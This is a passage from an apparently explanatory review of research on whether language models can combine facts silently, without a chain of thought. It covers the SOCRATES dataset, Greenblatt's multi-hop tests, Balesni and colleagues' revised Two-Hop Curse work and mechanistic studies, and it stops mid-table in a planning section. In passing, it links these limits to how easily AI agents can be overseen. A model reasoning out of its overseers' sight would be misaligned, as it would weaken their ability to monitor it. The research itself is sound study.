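Yang and colleagues built a dataset, SOCRATES, to remove these shortcuts. They took pairs of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, choosing kinds of facts that are well known separately but that people rarely mention together. They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. This is an approximation, because outsiders can't search the training data of models like GPT-4o. They also checked against Google Search, and the high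 scores on some types of question held up. The final dataset has 7,232 questions.

The researchers also filtered the questions separately for each model, keeping a question only if the model answered both of its single-fact questions correctly. They then asked a version with the subject removed, such as which country hosted the Olympics "in the year the person was born". They excluded the question if the model still gave the right answer, because it could have been guessing. They also excluded replies that stated the bridge entity or listed several possible answers. A model's latent composability is the share of the remaining questions it answers correctly, which is one minus the compositionality gap on those questions.

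| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

These were the two best of the 41 models tested. The overall scores are low because the bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166. A different mix of questions would have given a very different average, so the overall figure means little by itself. The country scores rest on at most 166 questions, so they are less precise, but sampling error can't account for a difference of more than 75 points.

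With a chain of thought, GPT-4o answered 92.8% of all questions correctly, and the models' scores varied much less across types of bridge entity than they did without one. On the year questions, accuracy is therefore far higher with a chain of thought, even though the model can recall the facts involved.

Yang and colleagues suspect that years are so much harder than countries because training text presents facts about the same country together more often than facts about the same year. They also examined a smaller model, Mistral 7B, with a method called Patchscopes, which copies the activations from one point in a question into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there. The continuation can reveal in words what the activations represent. When they used activations from the end of phrases like "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", the bridge entity came out more often if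 it was a country than if it was a year. With years, the model often seems to fail at the first hop, although it can answer that hop as a separate question.

Some of the difference may also come from the names. One question is about the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. Yang and colleagues removed names that make the country obvious, such as the University of Washington, but even a less obvious name narrows down the possible countries. A person's name is a much weaker clue to their birth year. A high score on questions about countries may therefore overstate how well a model can look up an arbitrary fact and use it for another lookup.

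Average composability was about three times as high when the researchers built a similar set of questions without the precautions and scored the answers without the extra checks. But they still found some silent two-hop reasoning under the strictest check. The training data for OLMo 7B, a small model, is public, so they could confirm that it had never seen the subject and the answer in the same training sequence. At some point in its training, OLMo correctly answered 13 of 110 two-hop questions whose single facts it had learned. In 12 of these cases, it learned both facts before it began to answer the combined question correctly.

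### A comparison across 19 models

Balesni and colleagues compared 19 models with and without a chain of thought, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5 and including several sizes of Claude and Llama. They left out models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o-series, because they couldn't always prevent that reasoning. For each model, they sampled 1,500 questions from 71,569 that Biran and colleagues had collected about real people, works and organisations. One example is who founded the record label of the band The Centurians. They scored only questions where the model could state both facts needed for the answer, and removed those it could answer from an incomplete version.

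Frontier models did worse without chain of thought, though the gap seemed to shrink in larger models. It is hard to tell whether the larger models reasoned better or remembered more, because the researchers did not check whether the subject and the answer appear together in training text. They warn that a model may have memorised the answer to the whole question. In SOCRATES, where memorised answers are much less likely, size helped only slightly: GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Memorisation may therefore explain part of the smaller gap in larger models.

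The direct scores in both studies also came from plain instructions, without solved examples or repeated questions, so they may be well below the best that these models could do silently. To address the problem that models may have memorized the answers, Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts, while Greenblatt combined real facts in ways that nobody is likely to have written down.

### Greenblatt's longer chains

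Greenblatt, who also ran the tests with filler tokens and repeated problems, starts each chain with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number determines the next answer, which may be the element with that atomic number, the state at that position in the order of joining the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number. A further step can go from a state to its motto or flower, or from a prize winner to a date of birth.

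One two-hop question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question might ask for the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining the union equals neon's atomic number. Neon is element 10, the tenth state was Virginia, and its flower is the dogwood. A training document is unlikely to link neon to the dogwood.

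Greenblatt also guarded against guessing by using types of question with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", because that phrase is so common in training text that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would turn two hops into one. As a check, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 each hop separately, and it got 99.7% right. When it could reason in writing, it got 96.8% of the full chains right.

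| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts with a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the count, they solved 46% and 17% of the two-hop questions, respectively. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so it solved fewer than 31% of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought. With one, it solved more than 95%, a gap of at least 64 points.

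All these chains have a number as an intermediate answer, as do the year questions in SOCRATES, where the best models of 2024 scored about 6%. GPT-4's 9.7% is close to that, although the prompts and questions differ. A score of 60% on this hard kind of question would mean that silent reasoning improved greatly within about two years of model releases.

How to interpret Gemini 3 Pro's results depends on whether it really answered silently. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt began the reply himself, showed the model 20 solved examples, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. He reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI providers, and the model might sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text. He put the probability that this had seriously inflated the results at a little under 10%. Gemini stayed near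 chance on four-hop questions, which he argues should have been easy with hidden reasoning. He also capped the output at 20 tokens, and raising the cap made little difference. The unusual prompt could also have made the model perform below its ability.

Gemini's accuracy seems to fall faster with the number of hops than a fixed chance of error at each link would predict. If Gemini made each link with a probability of 60%, it would solve 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions, close to the observed 34%. It would also solve 0.6³, or about 22%, of four-hop questions, but its accuracy on those was at or near chance. This looks like a limit on how many dependent lookups the model can make. But the four-hop questions also rely more on obscure facts, such as the day of the month an Oscar winner was born, which may account for part of the drop.

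The familiarity of the facts affects two-hop accuracy. When Greenblatt kept only facts that he thought models would recall more easily, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, which he couldn't fully explain. A model may thus recall a fact well enough to answer a question about it but not well enough to use it in the middle of a chain. Whether Opus 4 needs a chain of thought to get more than a third of two-hop questions right could therefore depend on which facts are tested.

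### Which part of the chain is hard

In one of his control experiments, Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt. For each hop, Opus 4.5 received a table of the possible entries, such as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each year. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model solved every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of those with four hops. It can therefore carry out at least four dependent lookups silently when it only has to find matching text, so a general inability to take several steps in sequence can't explain its poor results when the facts come from memory.

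Another control still required models to recall facts but made the lookups independent. Greenblatt asked models to add several numerical facts, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died. A model can recall these facts in parallel and then add them. With the best prompts, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of two-fact sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. Accuracy was lower on longer sums, and it exceeded accuracy on chains of the same length by less than Greenblatt had expected. But even with six facts, Gemini's answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, and the typical total was close to 300.

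The most informative variation added a step to the two-fact sum by asking the model to name the element whose atomic number equalled the total. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and from 89.0% to 36.0% for Gemini. Models know which element has a given atomic number, so the extra step would be trivial if the total were already written out. Greenblatt excluded atomic numbers from the facts to be added in this version, but that is unlikely to explain the drop, because questions with an atomic number were about as easy as the rest.

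The controls show that Opus 4.5 can silently recall two facts and add them, and can follow a chain through tables in its prompt. But its accuracy collapses when it has to retrieve another fact from memory using a number it has just worked out silently. A chain of thought removes this difficulty because it turns the last step into a single-hop question.

### Euler, uranium and 128 attempts

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He turned this into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market. For the easier one, a model had to add uranium's atomic number (92) and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (76), which gives 168. For the harder one, it had to add Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube (6) and name the element with that atomic number, which is lead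 (82).

Greenblatt sampled 128 answers to each question. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the easier question right every time. On the harder question, Gemini was right about 80% of the time with filler tokens, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were wrong in all 128 attempts.

What does a score of 0 out of 128 establish? If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails 128 times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹²⁸. This falls to 5% when

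*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 2.3%

With 95% confidence, Opus 4.5 has less than a 2.3% chance of answering "lead" to this question under this prompt. This bound holds only if the attempts are random samples. With the randomness turned off, the model would give much the same answer each time, so 128 attempts would provide little more evidence than one.

The bound applies only to the single question. Opus 4.5 got 7.3% right on Greenblatt's larger set of questions of the same form, over three times the single-question upper limit of 2.3%. The two results are consistent because a model can be almost certain to fail on most questions and do well on a few. Bounding its accuracy on the whole class at 2.3% would require 128 failures on 128 different questions drawn at random from that class.

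Perfect scores need the same caution. Opus 4.5 answered the uranium question correctly 128 times out of 128, so its chance of getting that question right is at least 97.7%, but it solved only 85.7% of two-fact sums overall. The uranium question had also been public for almost three years when Greenblatt tested it, so a model could have seen the answer in training. The larger set of two-fact sums is much better evidence that Gao's prediction was wrong.

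The bound applies only to the specific prompt and question tested. Without filler tokens, Gemini answered the harder question correctly only 20% of the time. Testing a model with one prompt, however many times, therefore cannot show that it needs its chain of thought.

### Does the second hop start too late?

A leading explanation for the failures is that information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a forward pass. Balesni and colleagues illustrate this with the Imagine question. Suppose the model identifies the performer as John Lennon in layer 20 but stores the fact about his wife in layer 10. By the time it has the name, it has already passed the layer where it could have looked up his wife. If it stores the two facts in the opposite order, the chain can work.

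Biran and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Hopping Too Late* and found that models tend to identify the bridge entity in early layers and carry out the second hop in later ones. They then copied activations from a late layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use the layers in between. According to Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. The information was often present, but in layers too late for the model to use it. Writing the bridge entity down has a similar effect to copying the activations back.

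The explanation fits Greenblatt's controls well. Facts in the prompt are available to every layer, so the model can still use a result from a late layer to find the next one. Two facts in a sum don't depend on each other, so the model can look both up in the same layers. Only the chains from memory require the model to retrieve a fact above the layer where the previous hop ended.

A model could get around the problem by storing facts in more than one place. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* compares how much transformers of different sizes can learn from sets of two-hop questions. The results support the hypothesis that a model must learn each fact twice to answer such questions silently, but only once if it can write out the bridge entity. Silent two-hop reasoning would then be possible, but it would use more of the model's capacity to store facts.

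Layer order can't be the whole explanation, however. Balesni and colleagues argue that if facts sat in random layers, the two facts in a question would be in the right order about half the time, and more often if the model stored some facts twice. Yet the best models in SOCRATES solved only about 6% of the questions with a year in the middle. If a lookup takes up several layers, fewer than half of all pairs would leave enough room for both lookups, but it is hard to explain a figure as low as 6% this way, or why models do so much better when the middle answer is a country.

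### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity in a chain becomes readable from a model's activations. It tested two small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions with up to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset. If a model works through the hops in order, the bridge entities should become readable at lower layers than the final answer.

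These averages are for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, on questions it got right. The subject is the person or thing the chain starts from, such as the song in the Imagine question.

| Hops | First layer with the first bridge entity, at the subject | First layer with the final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two hops, the bridge entity is readable in an earlier layer than the final answer, as expected, but with four hops the answer is readable before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and conclude that models don't always resolve a chain one hop at a time. In their account, the lower layers recall many facts loosely related to the question, which can include the answer, and attention in the higher layers then selects among them.

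The inversion is evidence against a strict sequence of hops, but it may reflect shortcuts more than latent reasoning. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41% of the four-hop questions for which it knew every fact (275 of 672). In Greenblatt's tests, far more capable models were near chance on four hops. A small model from 2024 is unlikely to be better at long chains than Gemini 3 Pro, so many of the MQuAKE questions probably have answers that a model can reach by association. If so, one would expect the answer to surface early, as it does in layer 4. Liu and colleagues describe a shortcut as this early signal deciding the answer directly.

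An entity can also be readable from the activations without affecting the answer. When Liu and colleagues disturbed the low-layer activations at the end of the question, the probability of the right answer fell markedly in GPT-J. In Llama 3, the more capable model, this had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject. The early signal thus seems to matter less in better models, and nobody has shown how much it contributes in a model the size of Gemini or Opus. For two-hop questions, where Liu and colleagues saw no inversion, it remains plausible that the second hop comes too late.

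### Newer models

The point at which models start to fail varies by model. Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions the models had to answer directly. Without filler tokens, DeepSeek V3 correctly gave the last letter of the name of a capital city, or of a similar bridge entity, 61% of the time, and Kimi K2 69%. These figures are hard to compare with Greenblatt's because a letter is much easier to guess than a Nobel laureate. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly solved sums of two recalled facts, but DeepSeek V3 scored 21% on them, Kimi K2 27%, and the later Kimi K2.5 39%.

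The researchers could also read intermediate results from the activations of the open models. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong with ten dots after the question, its activations usually contained both facts but not their total. So DeepSeek V3 mainly failed at the addition, a step earlier than Opus 4.5, which could add two recalled facts but rarely use the total for another lookup.

Greenblatt's scores are already out of date for frontier models. In an early test, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, was much better at multi-hop questions without a chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a selection of problems that Sol did badly on, Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. Because the problems were selected this way, the results exaggerate the difference between the two models and can't be used to estimate accuracy on multi-hop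 questions in general. But they do show that the near-chance scores of late 2025 are not a limit on what later models can do silently.

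## Chained questions about invented facts

With real facts, researchers can't be certain that the answer to the whole question wasn't somewhere in the model's training data. Invented facts remove this doubt. Suppose an experimenter invents two characters, Russ and his spouse Hay, and a city called Showing where Hay was born. No earlier text links Russ to Showing. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on the marriage and the birthplace separately, then asks in which city Russ's spouse was born. If the model answers such questions directly and is right more often than chance, it must have combined the two facts silently.

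Balesni and colleagues ran four experiments with invented facts. Every question had two hops, but models answering without chain of thought failed completely in some experiments and succeeded in others. The failures came first, and the researchers drew a much stronger conclusion from them than they now defend.

### Two facts learned separately

For the first experiment, the researchers generated 693 triplets, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 of them, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once directly, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They worded each question and answer in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular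 sentences. This gave (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data. In the test, the prompt also contained 20 solved examples. When the two open models had to answer directly, the researchers allowed only tokens from valid answers, so these models could not write any reasoning.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the held-out two-hop questions with a chain of thought. When they answered directly, they did no better than chance. If a model gets none of 243 questions right, its true accuracy on such questions is very likely below about 1.2%.

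A model could score near zero and still have partial knowledge, for example if it ranked the right city second every time. To check this, Balesni and colleagues measured the loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the right answer, even if another answer remains its first choice. They could do this for the two open models, and the loss on the right cities was almost the same as on cities shuffled at random between the questions, so these models showed no preference for the right answer. Llama's direct answers also stayed at chance when the researchers left the chains of thought, or all the two-hop examples, out of the training data.

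This evidence comes close to showing that the models needed chain of thought. The models knew both facts, they had no shortcut, and the test was large enough. The researchers also included 13,500 examples of direct answers to two-hop questions in the training data, rather than relying on a single prompt. The main remaining doubt is whether teaching the facts differently would have helped.

### Controlling what happens inside the model

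In the second experiment, the researchers tried to remove two possible obstacles inside Llama 3 8B. One was that the model might store the spouse in a later layer than the birthplace, so they trained it in stages. Only layers 0 to 12 could change while it learned who was married to whom, and only layers 12 to 24 while it learned the birthplaces. Then all layers could change while it trained on the two-hop examples. They went through the stages twice so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier material.

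The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance, so storing the facts in the right order was not enough. The test was imperfect because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with a chain of thought, though the model could still do both.

The other possible obstacle was that the model might not work out the bridge entity. To address this, the researchers added a second training target, much like the one that taught a small network to multiply. It applied to the layer 10 activations at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge entity, such as "Russ's spouse". One version trained these activations to predict the name "Hay" as if it were the next word. The other trained them to resemble the list of numbers that the model uses for "Hay" when the name appears in its input. Neither version raised the accuracy of direct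 answers above chance.

A model can learn a rule for computing running sums in multiplication and apply it to new numbers, but it can't use a rule to work out whom Russ married. The error on the extra target fell to zero in training, but the models did not learn to produce the bridge entity in layer 10 for the held-out couples, so the experiment can't show whether having the name there would have been enough. Balesni and colleagues add that their target rewarded a model for finding the bridge entity but not for using it in another lookup.

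### Both facts in one document or prompt

The third experiment made the task easier by presenting the two facts together. In one version, Llama 3 8B learned both from the same training document, which read "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." The facts always came in this order because a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, as *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2024) describes. In the other version, the researchers did no fine-tuning and instead put the two facts in the prompt, mixed in random order with those of ten other triplets.

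Direct answers were now above chance in both versions. However, success with the shared document is weaker evidence of latent reasoning than it may seem. Because Showing follows Russ in the same text, the model can learn a direct association between the two, as the researchers point out. It then doesn't need to use Hay.

They also put other text between the two facts. A few sentences about Russ and Hay's heights and love of climbing made little difference. With facts about three other couples in between, accuracy fell but remained above chance. With ten other couples, it dropped to chance, although the loss was still lower than for random answers. These results don't rule out association either. If a document mentions four cities, a model that has learned only which cities appeared with Russ will pick the right one a quarter of the time.

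Putting the facts in the prompt rules out memory of a training document, but it also makes the lookups easier because the model can find both facts by attending to the text. Success still depends on training. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting statements. It also describes a three-layer transformer, trained on the same kind of task, that guessed for a long time before its accuracy rose abruptly to 100%. Claude Opus 4.5, a far larger model, solved all of Greenblatt's two-hop questions when the tables of facts were in its prompt. A model's failure with facts in the prompt therefore doesn't show that transformers lack the layers for two hops.

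### One invented fact and one real fact

The fourth experiment changed how the researchers interpreted the other three. Following a design by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), they invented only the first fact and relied on the model's existing knowledge for the second. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional woman, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and then asked who created her favourite language. The answer is Martin Odersky, which the model may have learned in pretraining.

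Balesni and colleagues built 17 such sets of about 20 invented facts each, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested 63 types of question. The average results were:

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invented fact alone | over 99% |
| Real fact alone | about 65% |
| Both facts, direct answer | about 20% |

If the two kinds of knowledge are independent, the model knew both facts for about 0.99 × 0.65, or 64%, of the questions. It combined them in roughly 20/64, or 31%, of those cases, which leaves a compositionality gap of about 69%. This estimate is rough because accuracy varied a lot between question types.

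No training text can have stated who created Nadia's favourite language, so memory of the full answer can't explain the 20%. Guessing is a more serious concern, because an attribute such as a programming language's type has only a few common values. But the loss on the correct answers was also well below the loss when answers were shuffled between questions. A model that relied only on how common each answer is would have the same loss in both cases, so Llama must have used the invented fact to find at least some of the answers.

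The model did this even though its fine-tuning data, unlike in the first experiment, contained no two-hop questions and only one wording of each fact. The researchers also trained for 20 passes through the data instead of one, at a different learning rate. In preliminary tests, however, neither these settings nor the number of wordings explained the difference between the two experiments.

### How the conclusion changed

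In November 2024, Balesni, Korbak and Evans published *The Two-Hop Curse*, which reported the failures with two invented facts, the attempts to fix them from inside the model, and the tests with both facts in one document or prompt. They had not yet done the experiment that combined an invented fact with a real one. They named the failure the two-hop curse and concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts silently.

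They also tested nine large models on real facts, as supporting evidence. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, gave no correct direct answers in about half of the question categories, although it answered some questions correctly with a chain of thought in most of them. They attributed the correct direct answers to facts that appear together in training text. Based on these results, they suggested that AI agents might be easier to oversee.

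The researchers have since marked that version as outdated and rewritten it as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They kept the first experiment and its result but dropped the broad conclusion. The new version calls it undeniable that language models can combine two facts silently. It also warns that memorised answers and shortcuts can produce spurious success, and that artificial experiments can produce spurious failure when they differ too much from the way developers train frontier models.

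The mistaken premise was that the direct score was the best the model could do silently. The researchers had tested it seriously, with solved examples, further training and two kinds of intervention inside the model, but always on the same sort of facts, taught in much the same way. These fine-tuned models may well be unable to combine the invented spouses and birthplaces without a chain of thought, but that limit doesn't extend to two-hop questions in general.

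The premise that the models knew the individual facts also looks less secure. They could recite each fact, but that may not be enough to use it in a chain, as with Greenblatt's real facts. Studies of real facts also usually test this premise by checking recall of each fact on its own, so they may have the same weakness.

### The bridge entity as output and input

Balesni and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures but admit that it doesn't fully account for why models succeed when one of the facts is real. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to output the name Hay. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to Hay as an input. To answer a two-hop question silently, the model has to use its internal representation of Hay as both output and input, and a representation that is good for producing the name may be useless for the next lookup.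 A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes the name and then reads it like any other word.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) supports this account with a small change to the training data. Alongside the single facts, the model learns to map each bridge entity to itself, so the input Hay must produce the output Hay. This adds no new knowledge but links the two representations, and models trained this way could give two-hop answers in synthetic tasks where they had failed without it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) locates the mismatch between layers. In the failures it studied, the lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn it into an output instead of using it for another lookup. Training the model to reuse the same layers improved its answers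 considerably.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides the most direct test on larger models. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changes to real facts, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new citizenship, but when asked directly for the head of state of that person's country, they often named the old country's head of state. In 25 to 56% of their errors, they answered with the new country itself.

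Shi then compared the activations at a phrase such as "her country" with the original model's activations when it reads "This is about Japan". In layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B, the phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of the questions before fine-tuning and only 38% after. The second lookup still worked but hadn't received the right input. When Shi replaced the activations at the phrase with those from reading the new country's name, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%.

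Shi turned this into a training method by adding a target that pulls the activations at the phrase towards those from reading the name. On Balesni and colleagues' test with one invented and one real fact, direct accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% | 17% |
| Bridge must predict its own name | 20% | 22% |
| Bridge must match the activations from reading its name | 41% | 49% |
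| Question names the real entity outright | 66% | 67% |

The last row shows accuracy on the second hop alone, which is a rough ceiling. Llama reaches about a quarter of that ceiling with ordinary fine-tuning and nearly three quarters with Shi's method. The training used no two-hop questions, so the gain came from changing how the model stored the first fact.

The scores on the changed facts need more careful interpretation, because Shi's main measure there accepts any reply of up to ten tokens that contains the right answer. A model could write "Japan" before the answer, which would be a very short chain of thought. Shi also reports a stricter score that rejects such replies. Under that score, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 71% to 50% on the changed facts, and from 54% to 35% on similar questions about facts it already knew. Shi's method still came out ahead, but about a third of the replies that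 the main measure had counted as correct failed the stricter one.

A single author produced these results, and other researchers have not yet had time to check them. They also apply only to bridge entities that the model already knows. Before fine-tuning in the first experiment, Llama did not interpret Hay as a person, so there was nothing to match the activations to. Shi's method therefore may not help with two invented facts, though the same account might explain why they are so hard to combine.

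### Storing each fact twice

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* bases its explanation on how much a model must store. Consider 1,000 people, each with 17 relations to the others, such as mother or boss. It takes about 10 bits to specify one person out of 1,000. There are three ways to answer every question of the form "Who is Bob's mother's boss?":

| Method | Bits needed |
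|---|---|
| Store each relation once and look it up twice | 1,000 × 17 × 10 = 170,000 |
| Store each relation twice, in earlier and later layers | 2 × 170,000 = 340,000 |
| Memorise every two-hop answer separately | 1,000 × 17 × 17 × 10 = 2,890,000 |

A transformer can return to its earlier layers only by generating a token, so it needs a chain of thought to use the first method.

Earlier research had found that a well-trained transformer stores about two bits per parameter. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* uses this figure to infer how a network has learned to answer two-hop questions. The researchers trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 invented people, and measured how much each network could store. When the networks answered directly, the results fitted storing each fact twice much better than the alternatives,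 but when they used a chain of thought, the results fitted storing each fact once.

The measurement is rough. On single facts, the networks stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, and the researchers searched the activations for the intermediate answers but did not find them. A separate test gives stronger support. If a network needs two copies, it should answer a new two-hop question only if its training included another question with the first fact as the first hop and another with the second fact as the second hop. When the researchers withheld different kinds of questions from training, the results matched this prediction every time.

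This would explain why the models in the first experiment failed. The facts about the 243 held-out couples appeared only in single-fact questions, so training didn't push the models to store a second copy where a chain could use it. Other results fit this explanation less well. Forcing the birthplaces into later layers should have made a second copy unnecessary, but it didn't help. In the fourth experiment, the model was never trained on a longer question with Nadia's favourite language as the first hop, yet it used this fact about a third of the time. A larger model pretrained on ordinary text must have some other way to make a new fact usable.

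### More hops, more training data

If silent chains depend on having seen similar chains in training, longer ones should need more examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how many in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on invented people. Their larger dataset had 500 people in five groups, and each person had 20 relations, such as instructor or teacher, to people in the next group. A three-hop question might ask for the teacher of the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer. The training data contained every individual fact and a random sample of the chained questions, each with only its final answer. The test used questions the model had not seen.

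| Chained questions in training | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100% |

The model learned to answer even four-hop questions perfectly without seeing a chain of thought. It needed ten times as many examples for three hops as for two, and ten times as many again for four. In the smaller dataset, which had 250 people and 10 relations each, the number of examples needed grew by a factor of five and then four.

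Longer chains require more training examples because the relations can be combined in more ways. Starting from any one person, there are 20² = 400 two-hop questions but 20⁴ = 160,000 four-hop questions. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. It still had to make four lookups, so the length of the chain itself did not create the need for more examples.

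The amount of training data needed grows more slowly than the number of possible questions. With 100 people to start from, there are 40,000 two-hop questions, 800,000 with three hops and 16 million with four. The successful training sets contained about 50%, 25% and 12.5% of those questions, respectively. A researcher who stopped at a million four-hop training questions would have seen 6% accuracy, which would have looked like strong evidence that the model couldn't do the task silently.

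Yao and colleagues also found that, inside the model that had learned four hops, the bridge entities became readable one after another in successively deeper layers. They prove that the number of layers a model needs to answer this way must grow in proportion to the number of hops. More data therefore can't remove a given model's limit on hops, but even a very small GPT-2 can learn to answer four-hop questions with enough training. Teaching the shorter chains first considerably reduced the amount of data needed, although it still grew with each hop.

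It is unclear how far these numbers apply to models trained on ordinary text. Such text contains far more than 20 relations, but its facts aren't random, and people don't ask about all combinations equally often. Still, the results suggest why current models might answer some two-hop questions but fail on most four-hop ones, even if they have enough layers for both.

### Exposure to chains in pretraining

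The models in Yao and colleagues' test had seen each starting person in many other chained questions. Karmim and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to combine facts from chains about some people can then do so for others. They invented 100,000 people with birthdays, employers and other attributes, and gave each one a friend and an enemy. All of them appeared in single-fact biographies, but only one group also appeared in pretraining text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

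Karmim and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models from scratch on this text, then fine-tuned them on questions about three quarters of the exposed group. They tried nine forms of the extra text. In the best case, the small GPT-2 gave correct direct answers to 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining exposed people. For people outside the exposed group, it never exceeded 2%, although in several tests it recalled at least 80% of the single facts about them. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 to 2% for both groups.

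Accuracy also depended on the form of the extra text. When the text always named the friend before giving the birthday, as a chain of thought would, two-hop accuracy was 2% even for exposed people. When it left out the friend's name, accuracy was 54%, or 71% if the facts were in a structured database format. Showing a model written reasoning therefore did not teach it to reason silently. This is consistent with the success of training that gradually removes written steps from multiplication problems, because that training makes the model work without the removed steps.

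The 76% may also overstate how much these models reasoned. The pretraining text combined facts about people who later appeared in the test, so the models could have stored some of the combined facts directly. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

Karmim and colleagues also conclude that models must see combined facts in pretraining to give silent multi-hop answers, which is too strong as a general claim about language models. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen had never appeared in any text that combined facts about her, and Llama 3 8B still answered about a fifth of such questions correctly. Llama is much larger than the GPT-2 models, which had at most 774 million parameters, and it was trained on a huge amount of natural text. But the bridge entity may matter more than size. Scala appears in many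 contexts in ordinary text, both as a language people choose and as one with a creator and a release year, while the friends of Karmim and colleagues' unexposed people were always unexposed too. A useful test would give an unexposed person a friend from the exposed group. If the model could then answer directly, exposure of the bridge entity would be enough.

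## Planning problems: stacking blocks, scheduling and finding routes

A planning problem asks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. Later steps depend on earlier ones, as in a chained question. A model can answer a chained question without writing the bridge entity, but the answer to a planning problem is usually the full list of steps. Even a direct answer therefore contains much of the working, which makes it hard to interpret gaps between accuracy with and without chain of thought on these problems.

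### Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, the standard test problem, blocks stand on a table, alone or in towers, and a hand moves them one at a time. If a block has nothing on top of it, the hand can pick it up from the table or unstack it from another block. The hand can then put the block down on the table or stack it on another block.

Suppose C is on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

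| Action | Position afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2. Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
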